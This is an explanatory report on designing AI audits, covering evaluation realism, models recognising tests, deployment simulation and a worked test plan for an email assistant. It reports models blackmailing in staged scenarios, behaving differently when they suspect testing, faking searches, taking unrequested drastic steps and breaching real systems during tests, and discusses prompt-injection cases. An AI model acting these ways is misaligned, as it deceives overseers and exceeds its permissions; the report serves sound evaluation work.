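Language models can make the same mistake. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed pairs of real conversations to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked which looked more realistic. The model tended to judge conversations less realistic when the user had asked for something harmful, although real people had written those requests.

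### Why results from artificial conditions may not carry over

Choong and colleagues, whose scenarios for financial firms appeared earlier, observe that AI systems often perform worse in operation than in the laboratory, and they suspect that unrealistic scenarios are partly why. Researchers often start with toy problems, and in sensitive fields they can rarely get enough real data, so they build and test systems on simplified or sanitised substitutes. The best examples of the resulting failures tend to come up at practitioners' workshops rather than in publications, so the evidence for this explanation is largely anecdotal.

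OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The aim was to see whether results on this set could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. Where the real rate changed by at least half, the set predicted the right direction 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. A representative sample of conversations predicted it correctly 92 per cent of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour.

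Real users wrote the prompts in both sets, so the main difference was the mix of cases. The result covers only one company's models and only forbidden content, such as sexual material, but it fits the warning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on hard cases don't represent ordinary use.

### How well models recognise tests

A model can also recognise from artificial conditions that it is in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and measure it in two main ways. They can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or they can search its replies and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for unprompted remarks about testing. The first method probably overstates how often a model would recognise a test unprompted, and the second understates it because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

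Researchers usually score prompted recognition by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly drawn test transcript as more test-like than a randomly drawn real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports the first systematic measurement, which used nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

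Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the measurement in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two kinds apart, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

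These scores depend on details that have little to do with awareness. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged agent transcripts from Claude models to be more like real use than transcripts from other models. Which model had produced a real transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Asking all models the same fixed questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Small differences between published figures therefore mean little, but every model scored well above chance.

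Williams and colleagues applied several measures to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model:

| Material | Identified as a test when asked | Model mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | Model reasons about how it is overseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Traditional alignment tests (tests for deception, cheating and similar behaviour) | 98.9% or more | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |

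The model seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model for themselves.

Models vary considerably in how often they remark, unprompted, that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which models played research assistants at an AI company. When it reasoned before answering, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1 per cent of cases, compared with 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Models that raised the possibility didn't necessarily believe it, and they often went on to treat the task as real. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate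 of about 9 per cent for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, or worse if it infers that nobody can be hurt. For example, an email assistant that recognises a mock mailbox might take less care over recipients because they don't exist.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training against scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized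 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when the researchers inserted or removed remarks about testing in the models' reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed.

That is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. But the same review cites a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In another study, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of tests and found that the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models.

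Making a test more realistic can also change which failures appear. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared plain and more realistic versions of the same alignment tests. In the plain versions, the simulated user often announced a harmful purpose, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic versions, the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually, and the model went along with it more often, even after it had noted the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5, by contrast, behaved worse in the plain tests. These differences may have little to do with whether the models recognised a test, since the realistic requests were also subtler.

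In the worst case, a model would misbehave only when it took a situation to be real. Suppose it does so in 10 per cent of those situations. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, auditors will see misbehaviour in 0.1 per cent of runs and users will see it in 9.5 per cent of conversations. None of these studies found a model whose behaviour depended so completely on whether it suspected a test, but the possibility still affects audits. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable.

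In an office product, the concern that a model will act differently if it suspects a test is greatest for behaviours it has learned to avoid, such as revealing a secret. A model that confuses two contacts named Sam will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test. The auditor should still read the model's reasoning, if available, and report how often the model mentions being tested.

### Building tests from real usage

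The most direct way to get a realistic situation and mix is to start from what users did. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds.
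4. The team records the rates as a forecast before release, then compares them with the rates in real use.

The paper uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample includes only users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats and business accounts. Software removed names and other identifying details, and the paper reports only totals. On all three measures in the table above, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, far closer than traditional alignment tests.

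The forecasts were useful but uneven. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Only 11 of the simulation's predictions were closer than assuming no change, and it was no better on average, though it did better where the rates really changed. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. The team attributes most of its large errors to technical differences between the test software and the real product.

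An auditor without access to private records can try the method on public conversations. The team also used WildChat, a set of conversations that volunteers let researchers publish in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. That accuracy may be enough to identify the more common problems in the drafting assistant, although few people would include a dismissal letter in a conversation they knew would be published.

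Auditors can learn little about rare disasters or new functions from a sample of real usage. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. A new function, such as sending email, has no past usage to sample, so the auditor has to write the scenarios.

Real mailboxes contain messages from people who never agreed to an audit. A safer method is to copy their structure, such as thread length, the number of contacts who share a name and the amount of junk mail, and invent all the content.

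### Building a full tool environment

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return. Auditors can't always connect a new model to real tools, so they often have another model invent the responses. These can be suspiciously neat. For example, an inbox search might return only the message the scenario needs.

Williams and colleagues tried to improve such simulations using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, a searchable store of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5 per cent of the time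 when it had all of them, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Kissane and colleagues evaluated Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that automates alignment tests, using a "realism win rate", the share of pairs in which a judge takes the test for the real thing. In Petri, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to help assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. By default, the auditor has to make up the product's standing instructions, tools and files. Kissane and colleagues gave it a library of real ones to copy or adapt.

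Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and ran the target model inside a real programming product, such as Claude Code, while the auditor model controlled what the target saw. An auditor of the email-sending assistant can similarly test the finished product with a mock mail server, rather than sending prompts to the bare model.

Making the environment more realistic doesn't make a suspicious task look normal. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool response, from suspicion caused by the task. They imitated Claude Code closely, and on ordinary programming tasks even the best model could tell their simulation from real use only 62 per cent of the time. But when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, models easily recognised the test. Kissane and colleagues found something similar with a scenario in which a model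 could prevent its own shutdown. Using real tools and files left the win rate near zero, while rewriting the scenario raised it to 15 per cent.

A task that makes the model suspect it is being tested doesn't always spoil the test. Souly and colleagues point out that the model would probably be just as suspicious if the same task came up in deployment. For example, a request for every password in the company would look like a test in real use too.

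### Using models to rate realism

Automated ratings let an auditor catch unrealistic details before they reach the system being tested. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a classifier checks each message or tool response that the auditor model proposes and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. The developers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, removing claims that nobody was watching, and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

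For Claude models, the classifier reduced spoken awareness of testing by a median of 37.2 per cent, the rewritten scenarios by 21.7 per cent, and the two together by 47.3 per cent. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned testing in 20 per cent of transcripts would still mention it in about 10.5 per cent with both methods.

The improvement also led some models to overlook the planted opportunities, so the tests recorded less misbehaviour because those models never reached the point of choosing. An auditor who buries a confidential file in a realistic mailbox should therefore check that the assistant opened it. If it didn't, the run didn't test whether the assistant would leak the file.

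Ahlqvist and colleagues use the model under test as the critic. The auditor model drafts several versions of its next step, a copy of the tested model explains what makes each one look artificial, and the auditor model revises them. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. This gives the tested model some influence over its own test. They saw no sign that any model exploited this influence, but they didn't study this in depth.

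The improvements in realism win rate were large in relative terms, but most of the tests remained easy to recognise:

| Method | Model under test | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of real instructions, tools and code (Kissane and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Real programming product (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
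| Repeated criticism and revision (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

If a judge couldn't distinguish a test from real use, the test would score 50 per cent. The methods aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, judges and real transcripts differed.

Extra realism also uses resources that could go towards more attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing to run longer tests, with up to 235 steps instead of 30. The worst behaviour in these tests was more serious than in the realistic ones, but the longer tests were easier to recognise as tests. An auditor who wants to find as many failures as possible may do better with more attempts. Realism matters more when the auditor wants to draw a conclusion from a test that finds no failures.

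### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Some tests are artificial on purpose. In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", models played assistants with a goal to pursue at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an employee who might get in the way of that goal was having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

The AI publication *Transformer* interviewed one of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* He acknowledged that the team closed off the alternatives until the harmful option looked best. But he denied that this amounted to telling the model what to do, since it could always accept being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger added that the team had stated prominently that this was a stress test and didn't represent normal use.

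*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that scheming research risks the same mistakes. Critics of the blackmail scenario object that nobody knows whether the models would have done the same in a less contrived situation, so the result is little evidence of how often such behaviour will occur.

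In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, harrymayne1 describes the critique's main recommendations, such as proper control conditions and clear definitions, as relatively uncontroversial, but suspects that people disagree about how far existing studies fall short of them.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. The frequency of a behaviour in use is a product:

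frequency = P(situation arises) × P(behaviour, given the situation)

A contrived test can help estimate how often a model misbehaves in the situation as staged, but not how often such situations arise. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in half of the staged runs, and a comparable situation arises once in 10 million conversations. The behaviour would then occur once in 20 million conversations. That is far less often than a headline saying "half" would suggest, but a service with a billion conversations a year would still see 50 cases. Critics are right about the test's limits, but a demonstrated possibility can still matter, as defenders argue.

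Later work supports one of the critics' claims, that small changes to a scenario can remove the behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to consult. In the more realistic tests, which never combined these conditions, the model raised its concerns inside the company instead. They also cite a study of Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost nothing.

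An auditor can make a contrived test more informative by changing one element at a time. Souly and colleagues did this when models refused to help with safety research. Changing the purpose of the research affected the refusals, but removing the threat that the research would change or replace the model itself made no overall difference. If an assistant emails a regulator in a test, the auditor should rerun the scenario with a manager the assistant can ask, and report both results.

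Different tests therefore support different claims:

| Kind of test | What a failure shows | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contrived stress test | The system can fail in this way under these conditions | It withstood this pressure, unless it recognised the test |
| Stress test with one element changed at a time | Which conditions bring about the failure | Which conditions aren't enough to cause it |
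| Faithful staging of a rare event | The system would probably fail in some cases if the event occurred | The failure rate in that event is probably low, if there were enough runs |
| Representative sample of real use | Roughly how often users will meet the failure | Common failures are unlikely, but rare or new ones remain possible |

### When realistic tests harm outsiders

A test is most realistic when run in the real environment, but a system that can reach real people can harm them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with live internet access. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on 4 August the institute published an account of unauthorised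 access to GitHub, a website where programmers store code, during its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent. At that rate, an audit of only ten runs would have a 57 per cent chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. These were tests of highly capable models, and an office assistant may behave quite differently. But both organisations specialise in testing, so an auditor with fewer resources shouldn't count on avoiding such accidents just by being careful.

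Williams and colleagues describe the underlying dilemma. Reconstructing the outside world exactly may be impossible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems can cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. For the sending assistant, a few limits remove most of the danger at little cost in realism:

- **Simulated recipients.** The auditor controls every address in the test, and the mail server records outgoing messages without delivering them. The addresses should look ordinary, because a contact at "example.com" is an obvious clue.
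- **Isolated accounts.** The test mailbox has its own account and contains no passwords that work anywhere else. Its calendar and file storage should be separate from the company's too.
- **A closed network.** Ordinary software blocks all traffic to the outside, and copies stand in for the websites that the assistant needs. Telling the model to stay inside the test is not enough. Before the first run, the auditor should try to reach an outside address that the auditor owns, to confirm that the block works.
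- **A way to stop.** Software ends the run after a set number of messages or minutes, and a person watches the network records and can end it sooner.

The auditor should write these limits down before starting. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt the formal rules of engagement used in computer security. For a small audit, a page may be enough to state which systems the testers may touch, who can stop the test, and whom to tell if something escapes. Outsiders need a prompt warning of any accident so that they can protect themselves.

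If the maker wants evidence from real work, it can introduce the assistant in stages. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) proposes such a sequence for software that assigns tasks to agents. The team first replays old records whose owners have consented. It then runs the new system in "shadow mode", where the system makes decisions that are not carried out. After that, the system handles low-risk tasks under strict limits, with a person available to take over. In shadow mode, the sending assistant could address and write replies to a consenting employee's real mail while she continued to send her own. Comparing the assistant's choice of recipients with hers would reveal many addressing mistakes before the assistant was allowed to send anything.

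## A worked selection for an email assistant

Suppose an auditor has 20 tester-days to examine the sending assistant. The maker supplies a safe test mailbox, so the testers can use that time to write, run and judge tests. The auditor plans to spend 16 days on listed scenarios and 4 on open exploration. Figures in this example are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Merging the candidates

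The four sources yield 15 entries, and a tester adds another from her own experience. She has seen two out-of-office messages trigger each other, and wonders whether two customers' assistants could keep replying to each other all night.

The auditor merges entries if one fix would remove them all, because otherwise a risk would get extra time just for appearing in several sources. The salary email to the wrong Sam, from the use case, is merged with "misaddressed email", from the list of functions. An outside fraudster's hidden instruction, the EchoLeak attack and the misuse of the sending function also become one entry. Mass mailing stays separate from misaddressed email, since asking "which Sam?" would not stop an email to 4,000 customers. This leaves 11 candidates.

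### The selection table

To rank them, the auditor estimates four quantities:

priority = *N* × *S* × *m* ÷ *C*

*N* is the number of events expected in a year across all customers, *S* is the average loss per event, *m* is the share of that loss that the assistant adds, and *C* is the number of tester-days the test takes. The result is the yearly loss that each day of testing addresses. This shortened version of the test-value formula assumes that every test is equally likely to find the weakness it targets and lead to a fix.

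| Scenario | Sources | Events a year | Loss per event | Share added | Days | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email goes to the wrong recipient | Use case, boundary | 10 | $10,000 | 0.9 | 2 | $45,000 |
| Hidden instruction sends data to an outsider | Misuse, boundary, incident records | 1 | $100,000 | 1 | 4 | $25,000 |
| User approves a faulty email unread | Boundary | 6 | $10,000 | 0.9 | 3 | $18,000 |
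| Reply makes an unsupported promise | Use case, incident records | 30 | $1,000 | 0.8 | 2 | $12,000 |
| Email includes a confidential attachment | Use case, boundary | 3 | $10,000 | 0.6 | 2 | $9,000 |
| Private message goes to a mass mailing list | Boundary | 0.2 | $80,000 | 0.5 | 1 | $8,000 |
| Colleague searches the inbox on an unlocked laptop | Misuse | 4 | $3,000 | 0.5 | 1 | $6,000 |
| Summary omits an urgent message | Use case | 10 | $500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $5,000 |
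| Two assistants answer each other all night | None | 1 | $2,000 | 1 | 0.5 | $4,000 |
| Fraudster writes fake invoices | Misuse | 100 | $5,000 | 0.002 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Someone plans an attack on a nuclear facility | Misuse | 0.01 | $10 billion | 0.000001 | 40 | $2.50 |

The fake invoices show why the share matters. They cause $500,000 in losses a year, more than any other scenario except the nuclear attack, but the assistant adds only $1,000 of that. The row for the nuclear attack, the exotic scenario, reuses the earlier estimates of attempts, damage and added chance of success.

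The row on unread approvals overlaps with others, because a user may approve a misaddressed email without reading it. This does not harm the ranking, but adding up the losses would count some of them twice.

The auditor works down the table and has time for the first eight scenarios, which take 15.5 days. The remaining half-day goes to the brief refusal check, which the auditor treats as a required minimum regardless of its expected loss. The scenario in which two assistants answer each other falls just below the cutoff, so a tester will try it during the exploration days.

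### Turning days into runs

By the calculation used earlier for a clean history, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure takes 59 runs if the failure rate is 5 per cent and 299 if it is 1 per cent. Suppose a tester can complete 30 varied runs a day when a person has to judge the result, and 150 when a program can recognise a failure. The days then buy very different amounts of evidence:

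| Scenario | Judge | Days | Runs | Failure rate the test would reveal with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Program | 2 | 300 | 1% |
| Unsupported promise | Person | 2 | 60 | 5% |
| Mass mailing | Program | 1 | 150 | 2% |
| Urgent message omitted | Program | 0.5 | 75 | 4% |

The hidden-instruction test gets 600 runs. This is a modest number, because successful teams in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest needed hundreds of attempts on average to beat one of the defences.

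These counts assume that the runs differ from one another. Suppose the assistant always mishandles 5 per cent of the ways people might phrase a request and never mishandles the rest. A tester who tries 59 different phrasings has a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. If she repeats a single phrasing 59 times, her chance is only 5 per cent, because all 59 runs give the same result. Repeats are useful once she has found a failure, because they show how often that phrasing fails.

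Most real cases lie between these extremes, and survey statisticians have a formula for them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use it to calculate how many independent opinions a group of similar auditors provides. It also works for similar test runs:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of runs and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of any two of them. With a correlation of 0.5, 60 repeats of one prompt are worth about two independent runs, and more repeats would never raise that above two. If the tester instead writes 20 unrelated prompts and runs each three times, each set of three is worth 1.5 independent runs, for a total of 30. The formula describes how precisely the runs measure an average failure rate, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of missing a failure.

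Results from the same person are also correlated, because someone who misses one error will probably miss others. In the confirmation test, 12 employees each see five planted errors, which gives 60 observations. If the correlation within each person is 0.25, those 60 observations provide as much information as 30 independent ones.

The tester should choose what to vary based on the weakness she is testing. To test whether the assistant emails the wrong person, she can change how many contacts share a name, whether the thread identifies the right one, and how the user refers to him. A run that only replaces "please send" with "kindly send" adds very little variety.

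### Four days for open exploration

One reason to keep a reserve is that the maker can read the same public lists of risks as the auditor. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They found that defence teams who know the risk categories in advance often strengthen the system against them, which makes those categories less productive for testers. One participant warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look where the defenders expect. Another was on a team of four that divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing else.

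If the sending assistant's maker has prepared for prompt injection and misdirected email, clean results on both are good news but reveal little about failures that nobody listed. Based on the selection table, the reserve also seems to displace little useful testing. Without it, 1.5 of the 4 days would go to the two assistants and the fake invoices, and the rest to extra runs of scenarios whose most valuable runs are already included.

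A larger reserve, perhaps 8 days, may be justified when the product is new and has no usage records, or when its engineers have already seen the test plan. In either case, the list is a weaker guide to what will go wrong. The extra days also leave time to follow up a surprising failure.

Part of the case for spending less time on exploration comes from the same interviews. Ren and colleagues describe pressure on testers to produce something new rather than test known weaknesses thoroughly. One manager told testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. An auditor can't know that without running the documented attacks. Exploration also gives poor evidence of safety, since a tester who changes her approach every few minutes can't tell how often any one failure occurs. A single day of exploration may be enough for a retest after a fix.

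The interviews show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are or how many flaws exploration finds. More than half the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The 20 per cent reserve is therefore a judgement. The auditor can improve it by comparing serious failures found per day in planned and exploratory work over several audits.

The auditor uses one exploration day in the first week, while a discovery can still replace a listed scenario, and the other three at the end, when the testers know the product well. One of those days goes to an office worker who uses email assistants but did not help write the list. Everyone keeps a log and rewrites any failure as a scenario that another tester can repeat.

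### When the ranking changes

Two changes would reorder the table. In the first, the maker removes the assistant's permission to send email, but the assistant still reads the inbox and shows text to the user. In the second, a clinic adopts the assistant that can send email, and its mailboxes fill with patient records. The auditor then multiplies the loss for each disclosure by ten and raises the loss for an omitted urgent message from $500 to $50,000, because the message might contain a test result.

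| Scenario | Original rank | Without sending | With patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | 1 | Vanishes | 2 |
| Hidden instruction | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Unread approval | 3 | Vanishes | 4 |
| Unsupported promise | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Confidential attachment | 5 | Vanishes | 5 |
| Mass mailing | 6 | Vanishes | 6 |
| Colleague at the laptop | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Urgent message omitted | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Two assistants | 9 | Vanishes | 9 |
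| Fake invoices | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Nuclear attack | 11 | 6 | 11 |

If the assistant can't send emails, the top four scenarios need only 7.5 days. The promise scenario ranks first, although the auditor lowers its estimated frequency from 30 to 20 a year because users have to send the drafts themselves. A hidden instruction is ten times less likely to get data out, since it needs another route, such as an image that the window loads automatically. The auditor could shorten the audit or spend the saved time exploring.

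If the assistant handles patient records, the omitted message rises from eighth place to first, and half a day of testing is no longer enough. That allows 75 runs, which have only a 53 per cent chance of catching at least one failure if the failure rate is 1 per cent. Two days would allow 300 runs, and the auditor can take the extra day and a half from the test of unsupported promises. Each day of testing also now addresses far more harm, which is a strong argument for a budget above 20 days. The clinic would also add scenarios, such as a reply that leaves out a drug allergy.

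A tenfold error in one likelihood estimate can also change the order a great deal, though the same error in every estimate would leave it unchanged. If misdirected emails are ten times rarer than the auditor thinks, their priority falls to $4,500 and the test barely stays funded. Any of the other seven funded scenarios would lose its funding after the same error. If the auditor had instead underestimated one likelihood tenfold, correcting it would move the two assistants to second place or the fake invoices to fifth, but the nuclear study would stay last, at $25.

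The middle of the table is therefore fragile, and the auditor should check those estimates before committing the days. An hour with the usage records might show how often users give only a first name. The hidden instruction needs different treatment because attackers adapt. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to assume that attackers know the available attacks. It also advises them to judge the likelihood of an indirect attack by whether an attacker can get text unnoticed into the material the system reads. Anyone can email the user, so a lack of past attacks is a poor reason to drop this test. OWASP also warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes solely because testers seldom observe them.

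### The record of exclusions

For every scenario left out, the auditor records the reason, who decided, and what would reopen the question. Part of the record might look like this:

| Left out | Reason | Who decided | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nuclear-facility study | The assistant adds almost nothing, and the study needs 40 days | Lead auditor | A customer at a nuclear site |
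| Fake invoices | Free chatbots write them equally well | Lead auditor | A feature that imitates a named supplier's letters |
| Email in languages other than English | No tester reads them | Lead auditor | A customer who works in another language, or more testers |
| The phone app | The maker didn't supply it | Maker, over the auditor's objection | Access to the app |

In the last two rows, unlike the others, nobody has judged the risk to be low. OWASP tells testers to set minimum coverage in advance and report every untested category, because "coverage gaps are findings". Testers who remove an attack because the organisation would accept its risk should save it in case the context or the organisation's appetite for risk changes.

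The auditor also needs to state the scope of the tests that did run. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They cite a survey of web addresses in which 82 were discarded because the readings might have been incomplete. In 74 cases, the tool had stopped exactly at its size limit, so the recorded data were genuine but might have covered only the beginning of a page.

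The same can happen in the wrong-recipient test. If 40 of the 300 runs time out before the assistant sends anything, the auditor has 260 results. If all 40 involved long email threads, the auditor has no evidence about long threads, however good the other results are. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule that "unknown scope is not coverage", long threads don't count as tested.

### What should trigger a new selection

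The record tells the maker when to return to the list. The main triggers are:

- a new tool or permission, such as access to a calendar or a shared mailbox
- a new model, or a substantial change to the standing instructions
- a new group of users, such as the clinic's staff
- an incident or near miss, in this product or a similar one

None of these changes requires a completely new audit. A new tool affects the scenarios that involve it and may add others, so the auditor can update those rows and see whether the order changes. A new model can affect every row, because the old failure rates no longer apply.

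Even one changed sentence in the instructions can matter. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three AI agents decide how much to contribute to a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which of them was eliminated. Chen changed only that rule across 33,924 games and seven sets of models, and the average share of agents eliminated varied by 22 to 58 percentage points within each set. The safest rule also depended on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was safest for Gemini 3 Pro but least safe for four of the others.

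This was a stylised game, so its percentages don't transfer to email. But it does show that a rule that was safe with one model may not be safe with the next. If the maker replaces the model but keeps the instruction "ask before sending to new contacts", the auditor should test that instruction again.

### Comparison with OWASP's planning phase

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual and described its draft in July, teams use the planning and scoping phase to define objectives, assemble the right mix of skills and set rules of engagement. During mapping, they compare the system's architecture with known lists of threats to produce a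 concrete test plan.

In the worked selection, the auditor makes the same preparations but maps the product before dividing up the days. This order suits a small audit, since the auditor can't estimate how long a test will take or how useful it will be without knowing which functions the assistant has. In a large exercise against an unfamiliar system, testers may learn so much during reconnaissance that an early ranking would be wasted. They could fix the total budget and the reserve during planning, and rank the scenarios after mapping.

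Japan AISI's guide puts the budget and the contract with any outside tester before detailed planning. This order is often unavoidable, because somebody has to pay for the planning, but it means the client chooses the number of days before anyone has listed the risks. The contract could provide for a review of that number after the risks are ranked, so that finding patient records in the mailboxes leads to more days instead of less thorough tests.

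The manual's exploitation and persistence phases cover what an attacker can do and whether the attacker's access lasts. However, five of the eight scenarios selected here need no attacker or snooping colleague, and a sixth, the unread approval, usually starts with the assistant's own mistake. An auditor who follows the manual's phases should therefore add ordinary mistakes to the test plan. The final phase is useful for both attacks and mistakes. NeuralTrust describes teams turning successful attacks into regression tests, and the auditor can do the same with the two Sams scenario.

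### Who chooses when the audited company pays

A company that pays for an audit has reason to prefer scenarios its product will pass. Ren and colleagues report that outside testers often negotiate their plans with developers and clients, whose priorities limit the scope of the tests. On the fifth day of one exercise, a participant's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. In another, testers reached the internal systems of a weather-prediction product, and the product's leaders angrily ordered them to stop. These are individual accounts, but in both, the company could influence the outcome without falsifying a result.

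Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team reviews itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line does the review |
| 2 | A separate organisation does it, and the audited company pays |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |

They place most third-party audits of algorithms at grade 2, and the audit of the sending assistant would also be grade 2. A higher grade doesn't guarantee a good choice of scenarios, and they warn that a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance", even with excellent independence.

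They also grade how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system. If the auditor uses the assistant's own model to suggest scenarios or judge replies, both may miss the same failures. Using a model from another family is an easy precaution, and a person should also judge a sample of the replies.

Developers accept part of the case for independence. Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the companies under assessment, says that outside assessments can, in appropriate contexts, build confidence in safety claims and add "robust methodological independence". This is a useful concession, but an assessor who may only run the client's list of tests has little of that independence.

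The company has legitimate reasons to take part, since it knows the product, can supply usage records and past complaints, and must be able to stop a test that endangers real customers. It may also add scenarios. The auditor should make the final choice within the agreed budget, and the report should name any scenario the company blocked, as the record does with the phone app. The auditor can share the listed scenarios beforehand but should keep the plans for the exploration days private, so that the maker's engineers can't prepare for those too.

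Even if the auditor controls the list of scenarios, the maker can affect which ones are tested by influencing the estimates. Suppose the maker says that recruiting employees for the confirmation test will take 8 days instead of 3. The test's priority drops from $18,000 to $6,750, behind the mass mailing, and the 4.5 days left at that point are too few to run it. The test is dropped without anyone striking it from the list, though the maker may be right about the time. The auditor should record who supplied each estimate and get a second opinion on any that removes a scenario.

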